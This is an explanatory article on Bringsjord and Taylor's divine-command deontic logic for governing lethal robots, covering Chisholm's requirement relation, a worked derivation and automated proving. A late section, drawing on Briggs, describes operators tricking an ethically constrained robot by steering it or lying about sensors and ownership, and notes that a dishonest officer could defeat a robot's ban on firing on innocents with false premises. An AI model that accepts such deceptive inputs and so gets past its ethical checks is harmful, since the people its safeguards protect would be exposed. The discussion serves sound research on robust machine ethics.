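# The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics of Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor

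## What Bringsjord and Taylor proposed, and why

"The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics" is a chapter by Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor in Lin, Abney and Bekey's *Robot Ethics* (2012), an MIT Press collection on the ethical and social questions robots raise. Bringsjord and Taylor proposed to control a lethal robot with a formal logic. People supply statements of what they take God to command, a computer derives the robot's obligations from those statements, and the robot acts accordingly. The title refers to divine-command theory, the view that acts are obligatory, permitted or forbidden because of what God commands.

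Bringsjord directs the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York. The lab's projects vary widely, but all use tools based on reasoning. According to a biographical article, *Selmer Bringsjord*, he earned his doctorate in philosophy at Brown University, where Roderick Chisholm taught him. Chisholm's work on the logic of obligation reappears in the divine-command proposal. Taylor was a regular collaborator. RAIR Lab's *Publication List* includes their 2011 chapter on guaranteeing that a robot's decisions are ethically correct, and their later work in which computers check and discover proofs in relativity theory.

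### Machine ethics and the demand for proof

The chapter belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, including by giving them ethical principles to reason with. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) gave as their first reason for studying the subject that machines' actions already have ethical consequences and will soon have more. Nevins (2019) surveyed the field in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a rabbinic opinion on how Jewish law applies to such machines, and found no consensus on whether to base machines' ethics on rules, the weighing of consequences, or virtues.

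The lab had taken a position on method well before the chapter. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) asked how anyone could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave well. They answered that the robot should take an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic chosen by humans, that the action is permissible.

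A deontic logic is a formal logic for reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. In the usual versions these notions are interdefinable: an act is forbidden when refraining from it is obligatory, and permitted when it is not forbidden. Bringsjord and colleagues used "deontic logic" a little more loosely, for any logic that formalizes an ethical code, meaning a set of rules and principles that specify which acts are obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Their example of a simple code was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story. No machine in 2006 could be trusted to work directly from English sentences like Asimov's, so someone had to translate the code into formulas first.

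The method then goes like this. Human overseers pick a code, *C*, and a logician writes it out as a set of formulas, $\Phi_C$. Two more sets of formulas go in beside it. One, $\Omega$, holds general truths with no ethical content, for instance that if one moment is later than a second, and the second later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The other, $\Phi_D$, describes the particular place where the robot works, down to the floor plan of the hospital. The robot may perform an action *a* only if

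$$\Phi_C \cup \Phi_D \cup \Omega \vdash P(a)$$

where $P(a)$ means that *a* is permissible and the sign $\vdash$ means that a proof leads from the formulas on its left to the formula on its right.

This rule is strict because it requires a robot to hold back when it cannot prove an action either permissible or forbidden. Bringsjord and colleagues added a second condition, that robots carry out all their relevant obligations, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions. The two conditions can conflict. One of the 2006 examples is a hospital code that forbids withholding pain medication in certain circumstances, but a robot that waits for proof that it may give the medication is withholding it. Bringsjord and colleagues planned to give human overseers an interactive reasoning system so that they could help with questions the logic could not settle alone.

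Bringsjord and colleagues insisted on proof mainly for the sake of trust. Software that has passed every test so far can still fail the next one, but a proof that it will behave as intended rules out such a failure. They also wanted proofs that people could read, so they chose natural deduction, a style of formal proof that moves from premises to conclusion by small rules resembling ordinary argument. Many automated provers of the time instead used a method called resolution, which hardly anyone can follow on the page. Bringsjord and Taylor kept to natural deduction in the divine-command chapter.

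In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, a set of slides from the same year, Bringsjord (2006) made a much stronger claim, telling the audience that logic was its only hope. The paper allows that some approach without logic might succeed, though its authors could not see one. This more careful claim is better, because a proof is only as reliable as what goes into it. If $\Phi_D$ wrongly lists a civilian as a combatant, or if *C* is a bad code, the robot will do wrong even though its proof is valid.

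The choice of ethical code therefore matters a great deal, and the 2006 method deliberately leaves it to the human overseers. In the slides, choosing a code is the first of four steps. The other three are to formalize the code, mechanize the resulting logic, and require a proof for every action. The paper lists utilitarianism, Kantianism and divine-command theory as possible choices. It also allows a blend, such as a utilitarian rule for the dosage of painkillers and a stricter duty-based rule for mercy killing. The 2012 chapter develops the divine-command option.

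### What divine-command theory claims

Divine-command theory is a position in metaethics, the part of ethics concerned with what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. According to the theory, if lying is wrong, it is wrong because God forbids it.

Divine-command theory is distinct from any particular list of commands. Suppose one believer holds that God forbids all killing, and another that God permits killing in a just war. Both can consistently accept the theory, since they agree about where obligations come from and disagree only about which ones there are. People can also follow a list of commands without accepting the theory. Many people keep most of the Ten Commandments because they think they are good rules, and would go on keeping them if they stopped believing that God had issued them.

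A robot built on the theory needs both parts. The theory alone implies only that an act is obligatory if God commands it, so somebody must add a premise about an actual command before the robot can derive what to do. The list alone would be enough to steer the machine, because a programmer could enter "do not fire on civilians" as an obligation without mentioning God. With the theory, the overseer instead enters premises about commands and the machine derives the obligations, so anyone who reads the proof can see which command each obligation follows from.

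This makes divine-command theory an awkward fit with one assumption of the 2006 paper. Bringsjord and colleagues thought it safe to say that any candidate theory would tend to treat harm to humans as unacceptable, except in extreme cases. That is fair for most of the theories on offer, but for divine-command theory it depends entirely on the list of commands. Most believers' lists prohibit killing the innocent. The theory itself, however, would make any act obligatory if God commanded it, so a robot that reasons from the theory would treat any commanded act as obligatory too.

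### The motives for the chapter

Bringsjord and Taylor explicitly give their system a military purpose. In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the volume, they describe it as meant for the ethical control of a lethal robot, working from "perceived divine commands". The lab had already been concerned about robots behaving immorally. Bringsjord's slides begin with robots on the battlefield, then in hospitals and in law enforcement, and warn that if such robots behave immorally "we are killed, or worse". A grant from the US Air Force's research laboratory at Rome, New York, paid for part of the 2006 work.

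That explains why an armed robot needs an ethical code, but hardly why the code should be religious. The law of war is the obvious candidate for a weapon, since states have signed treaties on the conduct of war but have never agreed on a list of divine commands. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier quotes a 117-page report that took this approach, aiming to build robots that conform to international law and behave better than human soldiers.

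The better argument for a religious code starts from individual people's preferences among ethical theories. Bringsjord and colleagues said in 2006 that their readers, and ethicists, have such preferences, and that the lab's goal was to supply technology to support them. A great many people, including soldiers, understand their obligations in religious terms. If the overseers who choose a robot's code are to choose one they hold themselves, some will want a religious one, and an engineer who offers only utilitarian and Kantian logics cannot provide it. This argument depends on the number of believers and does not require their beliefs to be true. It seems a good reason to make a divine-command logic available, but a weaker reason to install one in a weapon, which affects people who had no part in choosing the code.

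Divine-command theory was also technically attractive because much of the work of formalizing it had already been done. Most ethical theories exist only in prose, and turning them into formulas is long and contentious work. Chisholm had built a formal theory around the relation of requirement, in which one state of affairs, if it obtained, would call for another, and the philosopher Philip Quinn had stated divine-command theory precisely. Bringsjord, a former student of Chisholm, was well placed to use this work.

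### Endorsement or tool

Bringsjord and Taylor seem to have been offering a tool to people who accept divine-command theory, and the chapter does not seem to require that Bringsjord and Taylor accept it themselves. The word "perceived" strongly suggests this. A perceived command is one that somebody takes God to have given, and the derivation runs the same way if that person is mistaken or if there is no God. The 2006 paper states more directly, "We express no preferences over ethical theories." But Taylor was not an author of that paper, and it appeared six years before the chapter, so it cannot settle whether the two of them believed the theory in 2012.

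The lab's later work fits the same reading, however. It includes papers on engineering virtuous machines and on automating the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms that an agent foresees but does not intend. Researchers promoting a single theory as true would have less reason to formalize the others. Formalization has also spread beyond divine-command ethics. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), for example, presents a logic for Kant's formula of universal law, the test of whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle.

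Rabbi Nevins's opinion, which the Conservative movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none, asks among other things whether principles from Jewish law should go into autonomous systems, including weapons. In a note on earlier religious work, he mentions that *Robot Ethics* has a chapter modelling a divine-command approach and remarks that "there is no religious reasoning evident" in it. From a rabbi looking for predecessors, this reads as a mild complaint. The absence of religious reasoning is also what one would expect of a tool, because the believer who uses the logic supplies the theology as premises.

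### The chapter's place in the volume

Lin's *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press* gives the preface and contents of the collection. The divine-command chapter is the sixth of 22 and the last of three in the part on design and programming. The preface describes that part as concerned with programming ethics into a robot, which it calls an intuitive way to control the robot's behavior, and says that the discussion leads naturally to robots for war. The next chapter, Noel Sharkey's "Killing Made Easy", opens the military part. The divine-command chapter fits well just before it because it proposes governing a lethal robot by proof.

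The part begins with Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who defend building moral machines. In their scheme, as Nevins explains it, the lowest level is "operational morality", where the designers' values are fixed in the machine's operating limits, as in an autopilot that never banks steeply enough to alarm the passengers. The highest level is full moral agency, which no machine had. Between them is "functional morality", the capacity to assess some of the morally significant aspects of one's own actions. Allen and Wallach hold that this is both possible and necessary for robots with much autonomy. A robot running on the divine-command logic would have functional morality, since it would work out for itself whether an action was obligatory, but it would have no means of questioning the code it reasoned from.

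Allen and Wallach also concede that their earlier book, *Moral Machines*, may have encouraged the illusion of a technological fix for the dangers of AI. They say they should have thought more about the settings in which robots operate and about human responsibility for designing those settings. This criticism also bears on Bringsjord and Taylor, since a talk with "Logic to the Rescue!" in its title is at least as open to it.

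James Hughes's "Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots", which comes between these two chapters, draws on Buddhism for lessons on creating morally responsible machines. The Notre Dame reviewers discuss it together with Bringsjord and Taylor's, as the two chapters on the connections between religion and morality. They find that Hughes remains quite general, while Bringsjord and Taylor "become very specific and technical". They also find that much of Hughes's argument depends on conscious, self-aware machine minds, a possibility they thought still distant. This difference in what the chapters presuppose is at least as important as the difference in detail. Hughes's argument needs a machine with a certain kind of mind, whereas the divine-command proposal needs only a computer that can construct proofs and people willing to write down what they believe God commands.

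## How the logic derives an obligation from a command

The divine-command logic LRT* builds on Chisholm's theory of requirement and Quinn's formal statement of divine-command theory. The middle section of Bringsjord and Taylor's chapter is devoted to the logic, according to the table of contents in Lin and colleagues.

### Chisholm's relation of requirement

Most deontic logics begin with a symbol for obligation, usually $O$, and leave it undefined. Chisholm began with something more basic, a relation between two states of affairs, such as Ann's making a promise or its raining in Boston, which may or may not obtain. He presented it in "The Ethics of Requirement" (1964, according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch) and wrote it $pRq$, for "p would require q". In his example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, if Ann were to promise to meet Ben for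 lunch, that would require her to meet him. This is true even if Ann never makes the promise, just as it can be true that a glass would break if someone dropped it, even if no one does.

The requirement comes into force once Ann actually promises. In symbols, with a letter on its own meaning that the state of affairs obtains, a requirement for q is in force when

$$pRq \wedge p$$

A requirement in force gives Ann a prima facie obligation, meaning one that holds unless something cancels it. Suppose that on her way to lunch she comes across an injured stranger, and that she alone is qualified to treat him. Her promise and the stranger's injury, taken together, do not require her to go to lunch. Chisholm called this overriding. A state of affairs *s* overrides p's requirement of q when

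$$s \wedge \neg((p \wedge s)Rq)$$

Obligation in the full sense, which Chisholm called all-things-considered obligation, is then a requirement in force that nothing overrides:

$$Oq \;=_{df}\; \exists p\,\big(pRq \wedge p \wedge \neg\exists s\,(s \wedge \neg((p \wedge s)Rq))\big)$$

In words, q is obligatory if some state of affairs that obtains requires q, and no other state of affairs that obtains would remove that requirement when added to the first.

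The definition also handles an override that is itself cancelled later, without needing a special clause. Suppose an ambulance crew arrives and takes over from Ann. The promise on its own still fails the test, because the injury overrides it. But the definition needs only *some* state of affairs that passes, and there is now a larger one, made up of the promise, the injury and the crew's arrival. That combination requires Ann to go to lunch, and if nothing else intervenes, she is obliged to go.

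Chisholm held that prima facie obligations can conflict but all-things-considered obligations cannot. The definition does not quite guarantee this. Suppose p requires q, r requires not-q, both p and r obtain, and nothing overrides either requirement. Since r does not override p's requirement, p and r together require q. Since p does not override r's, p and r together also require not-q. So a single state of affairs, p-and-r, requires two incompatible things, and nothing in the definition prohibits that. To get Chisholm's result one has to add that no state of affairs does this:

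$$\neg(pRq \wedge pR\neg q)$$

This can be called the consistency principle. It looks harmless, but it does a lot of work once God's commands enter the logic.

Chisholm's $O$ applies to how things ought to be, whoever brings them about. For what a person ought to do, he added an operator $A$, where $Ap$ means that the person brings it about that p. The distinction matters when writing a code for an armed robot. "It ought to be that no innocent person is killed" gives the robot no particular task. "The robot ought to bring it about that no innocent person is killed" could require it to stop other people from killing. Most overseers would want a requirement narrower than either, that the robot ought not to bring about an innocent person's death. Chisholm also used the distinction to define acts beyond the call of duty, where the result ought to be but the agent may either bring it about or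 not, as when a bystander could run into a burning house to save a stranger.

### Duties that arise from failure

Chisholm had another reason to want a better deontic logic than the usual one. In a common version of that logic, an act is obligatory if it happens in every morally perfect world. A year before his paper on requirement, he pointed out in the journal *Analysis* that many obligations exist only because someone has done wrong. People who have behaved badly ought to apologize, but nobody apologizes in a morally perfect world because nobody there has done wrong.

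His example has four parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the people names. Smith ought to go to the aid of his neighbour Jones. It ought to be that if Smith goes, he tells Jones he is coming. If Smith does not go, he ought not to tell Jones he is coming. And Smith is not going to go. Writing $g$ for Smith's going and $t$ for his telling, a natural translation is

$$Og, \qquad O(g \rightarrow t), \qquad \neg g \rightarrow O\neg t, \qquad \neg g$$

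Many deontic logics of the time allowed the inference from $Og$ and $O(g \rightarrow t)$ to $Ot$. The other two formulas imply $O\neg t$ by ordinary logic. So Smith ought to tell Jones and ought not to tell him, although the story in English is coherent.

Chisholm may have thought the notion of requirement would solve the puzzle, and it does seem to help. Smith's going would require telling, and his not going would require not telling, so the two conditional duties become $gRt$ and $\neg gR\neg t$. Since Smith is not going, only the duty not to tell is in force. His duty to help Jones still stands, but it no longer produces a duty to announce a visit that will not happen. A robot's code would also need duties that apply after the robot has done wrong. A robot that has wrongly wounded someone should presumably call a medic, which is hard to express in a logic that describes only perfect conduct.

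### Adding God's commands

Quinn's *Divine Commands and Moral Requirements* (1978) addressed the religious half of the problem. In *Is the divine command theory defensible?* (2008), Chandler counts Quinn among those who restated and defended divine-command theory in full, while some other defenders had adjusted it to meet objections. Quinn set out to show that the theory's variants could be stated precisely in several of the deontic logics then in use.

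A formal statement of divine-command theory needs a way to express that God commands something. Let $Gp$ stand for "God commands that p". The most obvious formula for the theory is $Op \leftrightarrow Gp$, which means that something is obligatory exactly when God commands it. But the formula doesn't express that it is obligatory because God commands it, and would also be true if God simply commanded what was already obligatory.

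Chisholm's relation handles this better because it has a direction. In his terms, the theory's central claim can take the form

$$(Gp)Rp$$

so that God's commanding something would require it. This formula, which can be called the command principle, and the principles that follow are an illustration of how the pieces fit together. They are not a transcript of Quinn's axioms or of those of LRT*.

The command principle alone makes a divine command no stronger than a lunch promise. It creates a requirement, and some further fact might override it. A believer could accept that, but the usual form of divine-command theory is stricter and makes whatever God commands obligatory without exception. For that, the logic needs a supremacy principle, according to which nothing overrides a command. For every state of affairs *s*,

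$$s \rightarrow (Gp \wedge s)Rp$$

Supremacy allows exceptions only when the command itself includes them. If God commands rest on the Sabbath except when a life is in danger, the exception is part of p, so a medical emergency does not override the command.

The supremacy of commands has a practical advantage as well as a theological one. Under Chisholm's definition, an obligation holds only if no fact anywhere overrides it, which is very hard to prove. A robot with a complete floor plan of a building might still be unable to prove that nothing in the world cancels its duty. If commands are supreme, the robot doesn't need to look for overriding facts, because the principle already rules them out.

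The full theory also claims that nothing is obligatory unless God commands it, or $Op \rightarrow Gp$. A robot can derive its duties without this claim, but it may need it to derive permissions. To prove that it may open a door, for instance, it must prove that it has no duty to leave the door shut. A list of commands that never mentions doors does not prove this. Someone must also enter the premise that God has not commanded the robot to leave the door shut, perhaps by stating that the list is complete. This is a bold claim about God, but without a premise like it, a robot under the lab's 2006 rule would have to avoid many ordinary actions.

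### What it takes to mechanize the logic

Chisholm and Quinn wrote for readers who could fill in steps for themselves, but a computer needs every step spelled out. Bringsjord and Taylor address this need with LRT*, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewers describe as "a computational natural-deduction proof theory". A proof theory is a set of rules for which formulas may follow from which others, based only on their shape. Natural deduction typically has rules for introducing each logical word and rules for using it. For example, anyone who has proved both "if A then B" and A may write down B.

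Chisholm's definition of obligation can be turned into a rule of the same sort. $Oq$ can be introduced after proving, for a particular state of affairs p, that p obtains, that p requires q, and that nothing overrides the requirement. The definition needs a fairly expressive logic because it uses the phrases "some state of affairs" and "no state of affairs". Simple propositional logic cannot express these, since it only joins whole statements with words like "and" and "if".

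*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer 2020), a survey of the field, classifies the chapter's technique as deductive logic and its evaluation method as logical proof. The survey has a separate category for non-monotonic logics, which can withdraw a conclusion when new information conflicts with it. In ordinary deductive logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added.

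This is compatible with Chisholm's idea of overriding, in which a new fact cancels a duty, because the formulas themselves represent the cancelling. Before the injured stranger appeared, any sound proof of Ann's obligation had to include the premise that nothing overrode her promise. His appearance makes that premise false but does not invalidate the proof. A robot that had accepted the premise would have to remove it, and deductive logic alone does not specify how.

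### A short derivation

The example below illustrates the derivation but is not one of the chapter's own proofs. A robot has a person, *a*, in its sights. $Ix$ means that x is innocent, $Fx$ means that the robot fires on x, and $H$ means that an officer has ordered the robot to fire on *a*.

| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\forall x\,(Ix \rightarrow G\neg Fx)$ | For every innocent person, God commands that the robot not fire on that person | Premise |
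| 2 | $Ia$ | Person *a* is innocent | Premise |
| 3 | $H$ | An officer has ordered the robot to fire on *a* | Premise |
| 4 | $H\,R\,Fa$ | Such an order would require the robot to fire | Premise |
| 5 | $G\neg Fa$ | God commands that the robot not fire on *a* | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 6 | $(G\neg Fa)\,R\,\neg Fa$ | That command would require the robot not to fire | Command principle |
| 7 | $\forall s\,(s \rightarrow (G\neg Fa \wedge s)\,R\,\neg Fa)$ | No fact overrides that requirement | Supremacy principle |
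| 8 | $O\neg Fa$ | The robot is obliged not to fire on *a* | Lines 5, 6 and 7, by Chisholm's definition |
| 9 | $(G\neg Fa \wedge H)\,R\,\neg Fa$ | The command and the order together require the robot not to fire | Lines 3 and 7 |
| 10 | $\neg((G\neg Fa \wedge H)\,R\,Fa)$ | The command and the order together do not require the robot to fire | Line 9 and the consistency principle |

Line 8 establishes what the robot must do, and lines 9 and 10 show that God's command overrides the officer's order. The order did create a requirement to fire on *a*, but God's command also obtains, and the two together do not require firing, which is how Chisholm defines overriding. The same argument would defeat any other requirement to fire on *a*, so no number of further orders, from officers of any rank, would change the result.

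The robot needs line 2, the premise that *a* is innocent, to reach line 5 and prove its duty not to fire. How it could obtain that premise is a separate problem. Without the premise, it still could not prove a duty to fire from the order alone. No supremacy principle supports the order, so the robot would have to prove that no fact overrides it.

In the survey, Tolmeijer describes the logic as one in which human input "can be seen as a divine command for the robot". If that covers every human input, the officer's order in this example is itself a divine command, with the same supreme force as the prohibition. The chapter's phrase "perceived divine commands" better fits a narrower reading, in which people report what they believe God has commanded and their own orders don't count as divine commands. The narrower reading is also safer, as the next example shows.

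### When two commands conflict

Line 4 of the derivation treats an officer's order as a source of requirements in its own right. A strict believer in divine-command theory would reject that, because only God's commands create obligations. But the believer might well hold that God commands obedience to lawful authority, which is a common enough religious teaching. In place of line 4, the overseers would then enter a second command:

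$$H \rightarrow GFa$$

If the officer orders the robot to fire on *a*, God commands it to fire on *a*. The officer has given the order, so $GFa$ follows. Line 5 still gives $G\neg Fa$. Each command is now a fact that obtains while the other is in force, and by the supremacy principle neither can override the other. Hence

$$(GFa \wedge G\neg Fa)\,R\,Fa \qquad \text{and} \qquad (GFa \wedge G\neg Fa)\,R\,\neg Fa$$

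The same state of affairs requires the robot to fire and requires it not to fire. The consistency principle rules this out, so the premises contradict each other.

In a classical deductive logic, a contradiction makes every statement provable. From any statement A, one can infer "A or B", whatever B may be, and from "A or B" and "not A", one can infer B. A robot that can derive both A and "not A" can therefore prove that it may fire on anyone. Requiring a proof before every action then offers no protection, because every action can be proved permissible.

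The supremacy and consistency principles together prove that God never commands both an act and its omission, or $\neg(Gp \wedge G\neg p)$. Many believers would welcome this theorem, but it is a problem for a robot working from *perceived* commands. God may be consistent even when two overseers disagree about what God commands, or when one overseer draws conflicting commands from two passages of scripture. If $G$ means "the overseers take God to command", the theorem is sometimes false, and one of the principles behind it must be rejected.

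There are several ways to restore consistency, and each has a drawback. The overseers can withdraw or reword a command, for example by making it "obey officers, except when they order you to fire on the innocent". This keeps the principles intact and puts the decision in writing that people can read. But the logic doesn't determine which command to reword, and believers disagree about how to resolve such conflicts. Quinn (2002), in *Obligation, divine commands and Abraham's dilemma*, explains that when faced with the biblical command to Abraham to kill his son, a Kantian denies that God gave it, while a follower of Kierkegaard denies that the killing would be wrong. Rewording also requires people to foresee the conflict. Tolmeijer notes that when rules are strict, every exception has to be written into the rule, which can make it extremely long.

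Another possibility is to give up supremacy and let one command override another. The overseers would then have to say what each conflicting pair of commands requires, which in practice means ranking the commands. Other systems in Tolmeijer's survey do something similar. ETHAN, for example, handles cases where civil air navigation rules conflict. It ranks not harming people above not harming animals, followed by not damaging itself and not damaging property, and looks for the course of action that violates these principles least. Divine commands could be ranked in much the same way, but those low on the list would no longer be binding without exception.

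One could instead drop the consistency principle and accept that God's commands sometimes create real dilemmas. This removes the contradiction, because the logic no longer rules out a state of affairs that requires both an act and its omission. But the robot is then obliged to fire and obliged not to fire, so both courses are forbidden. This may fairly describe a tragic human situation, but it is little use for controlling a weapon, which will either fire or not fire whatever the logic implies.

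Rewording the commands seems the best of these options, provided that somebody finds the conflict in time. Software can help find it. Tolmeijer describes work by Furbach and colleagues that translates deontic logic into a form that an automatic theorem prover called Hyper can check for consistency. But the check would have to cover the situations the robot might meet as well as the commands, because "do not fire on the innocent" and "obey your officers" are consistent until an officer orders the robot to fire on an innocent person.

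## How a proof would direct a robot

A proof that a robot must not fire on someone starts from premises such as "person *a* is innocent". A working robot has to get such premises from its cameras and other sensors, and then turn the conclusion into movement. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes how the lab's robots are meant to do this. Whatever the robot perceives must become a formula. Automated reasoning then handles every step up to the choice of an action, which must also be a formula before lower-level software turns it into signals for the motors.

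In a robot under the divine-command logic, a camera might produce an image of someone at a window. Recognition software would turn the image into formulas about that person, *a*, for example that *a* is unarmed. The robot would add formulas that people wrote in advance, some about the building and others about what they take God to command. A theorem prover would then use all these formulas to try to answer a question, such as whether the robot is obliged not to fire on *a*. It would return a proof, a counterexample, or nothing if time ran out. Control software would then carry out the action or block it.

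In the 2006 method, a robot that gets no verdict must consult its human overseers and suspend its behavior until they settle the matter. For a weapon, that usually means holding fire, which is the safer mistake. But stopping can also do harm, as when a robot stops halfway through carrying a wounded soldier to safety.

Bringsjord and Taylor designed LRT* for this kind of control, but no one seems to have reported running it on a robot. Proofs in the logic test only the reasoning, not the sensing and translation before it or the movement after it.

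### The intensive-care demonstration

The lab had already worked through a hospital example, without religious premises, in its 2006 paper. Bringsjord and colleagues imagined an intensive-care unit in 2020 with two robots, R1 and R2, on the night shift. R1 looks after a patient on life support who should gradually recover. R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end its patient's life support without authorization, to supply organs to five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

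The example has four candidate ethical codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code, O is closer to common sense, and each has an extended version marked with a star. Bringsjord and colleagues ranked the four possible combinations of actions. In the best, neither robot does harm. Delaying the drug alone is bad, ending life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst. They then asked whether the best outcome was provable under each code.

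| Code | What it requires | Outcome if the robots comply | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | Worst or second worst, depending on R2 | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug | Worst | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | Best or second worst, depending on R1 | No |
| O* | R2 does not delay the drug and R1 does not end life support | Best | Yes |

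Code O fails because it contains no rule for R1. A list of divine commands could fail in the same way, by forbidding one wrong but omitting another.

The proof for O* depends on an assumption that the robots do what they ought. In the paper's notation, $\ominus_R P$ means that robot R ought to see to it that P, and $\Delta_R P$ means that R does see to it. The assumption is

$$\ominus_R(\ominus_R P) \rightarrow \Delta_R P$$

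If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to bring about P, it brings about P. Bringsjord and colleagues called such obligations stringent, and left human overseers to establish, using an interactive reasoning system, that the obligations in the example are stringent. So they demonstrated how to choose a code before the robots start work, and assumed the robots would obey it.

The proof also takes the ranking of outcomes for granted, and the ranking settles most of the moral question. A harsh utilitarian would presumably rank five saved lives above one, and on that ranking O* would no longer lead to the best outcome. The lab proved only that O* produces the result its supporters already wanted. This is still worth knowing, because codes often fail to do that, and O is one that fails.

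Bringsjord and colleagues implemented the example but reported no running times. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, later checked it independently. They rewrote the codes in standard deontic logic, translated the result for their theorem prover, Hyper, and tested whether O* could be in force while anything short of the best outcome was permissible. Hyper found a contradiction in 0.048 seconds, or 2.596 seconds including the translation. A second reasoner, Pellet, took 2.548 seconds. The results confirmed that only O* guarantees the best outcome. Almost all of Hyper's time was spent translating from one formal language to another, which is far easier than translating a camera image into a formal language.

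### The cost of finding proofs

The hospital example has only two robots and two actions and needs no statements about "all" or "some", but realistic codes do. Bringsjord and colleagues' sketch of a formula for Asimov's first law covers every robot, every human and every state of affairs that might injure a human. Chisholm's definition of obligation is similarly general. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every formula of this kind, whether it is provable. A robot's search for a proof might therefore never end. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, looked for such limits on machines' moral behavior and constructed an admittedly artificial case in which a robot has two choices, one of them clearly better morally.

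In its 2006 paper, the lab estimated that the code, the general truths and the facts about the robot's surroundings would total at most four million formulas, and argued that provers could already handle sets of that size fast enough. Bringsjord was less confident in his slides from the same year, where he wanted human help available "because machines are such dim reasoners".

That description is out of date. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) encoded ethical and legal theories in higher-order logic, an expressive logic for which general-purpose provers exist, so improvements in those provers also speed up the ethical reasoning. In their case studies, the lack of a guaranteed answer was often not a problem. Lyon and van Berkel's *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives a proof-search algorithm that always terminates for a family of "sees to it that"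 logics like the one in the hospital example. By November 2026 AI systems were producing proofs far larger than the ten-line derivation of a duty not to fire, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Speed still matters, because a weapon has less time to act than a mathematician has to find a proof. But getting correct premises is harder, and mathematicians mostly don't have that problem. Number theorists agree on what a prime number is, and they can check whether one number divides another without observing the world. "Person *a* is innocent" can't be established by proof alone. Somebody or something has to observe *a*, decide what counts as innocence, and enter the result, and a better prover won't correct a wrong entry.

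Current language models can draft formulas from English rules, which makes part of the translation easier. A proof checker can then confirm that a conclusion follows from a formula, but a person still has to read the formula and judge whether it means what the overseer meant, or what God meant.

### Getting the premises right

The people who supply the robot's "perceived divine commands" must first decide what counts as one. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020), for example, uses a Christian version of divine-command theory with the Ten Commandments as the commands. It notes that variations within Christianity may affect who deserves moral consideration, and opts for an inclusive approach.

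Even an agreed list of commands needs interpretation. Older English Bibles have "Thou shalt not kill" where many modern ones have "You shall not murder". As a formula for an armed robot, the older wording would forbid every lethal shot. The newer wording would forbid only those that count as murder, so someone would have to define murder in terms a robot can apply. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) identifies three main obstacles to getting autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war: shifts in meaning, the variety of the rules, and the need to reason about a situation as a whole.

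Ordinary speech is also hard to translate into logic. In the RAIR Lab's example, a commander tells a robot, "If you need the med kit, it will be at location bravo." A literal translation makes the kit's location depend on the robot's need for it, so a robot that did not need the kit could not infer where it was or direct a medic to it. The lab developed software to handle such sentences, but scripture contains many conditionals, and most are less straightforward than this one.

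In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner will act wrongly if its inputs are wrong. To isolate this problem, he chose a rule that is easy to reason about perfectly. The robot must not knock down any tower of soda cans that its operator doesn't own. The operator owns every tower in the room except the red one, and wants the red one knocked down.

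The robot refuses when told to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, and it drives through the cans because it has no rule that driving forward can knock down a tower. A programmer can add that rule, but the robot would need others for a red tower hidden behind another, or a neighboring tower that would fall onto the red one, and each new ability requires more rules. A robot that checked for every way an operator could trick it might have no time for anything else, which Briggs thinks would put military buyers off ethical controls altogether.

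Lying also works. The operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and a trusting robot believes it. If the designers make the robot prefer its own sensors, the operator says that the owner has given the tower away, which no sensor can check. If they make it distrust anyone who has given an unethical order, it also ignores people who merely forgot who owned which tower. Briggs concludes that the robot needs to work out what its operators believe and intend, but he doesn't claim to know how to build such a robot.

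This objection is serious for the divine-command robot. If God's commands are supreme, an officer's order cannot override the command not to fire on the innocent. But a dishonest officer can tell the robot that the man at the window has just shot a medic. If the robot accepts this, it no longer has the premise that the man is innocent, and the command no longer applies.

### Two later proposals from the lab

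Two of the lab's later proposals deal with parts of this problem. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord 2015) proposes an ethical layer between a robot's sensors and motors and all of its higher-level software. Every planned action, and ideally every change to the software, would have to pass through this layer. One reason given is that if the ethical controls are just another program, terrorists who steal a military robot can delete them and keep the rest.

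Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrated the idea with a medical robot that has an information-gathering module and an add-on for empathy, which obliges it to take care of a poor patient's needs. According to the robot's stored facts, the patient needs money, the robot must have money to give it, and the robot can get money only by selling drugs, which is illegal. Its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes inspection on its own, but when Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put all the statements together, a theorem prover called SNARK found the contradiction.

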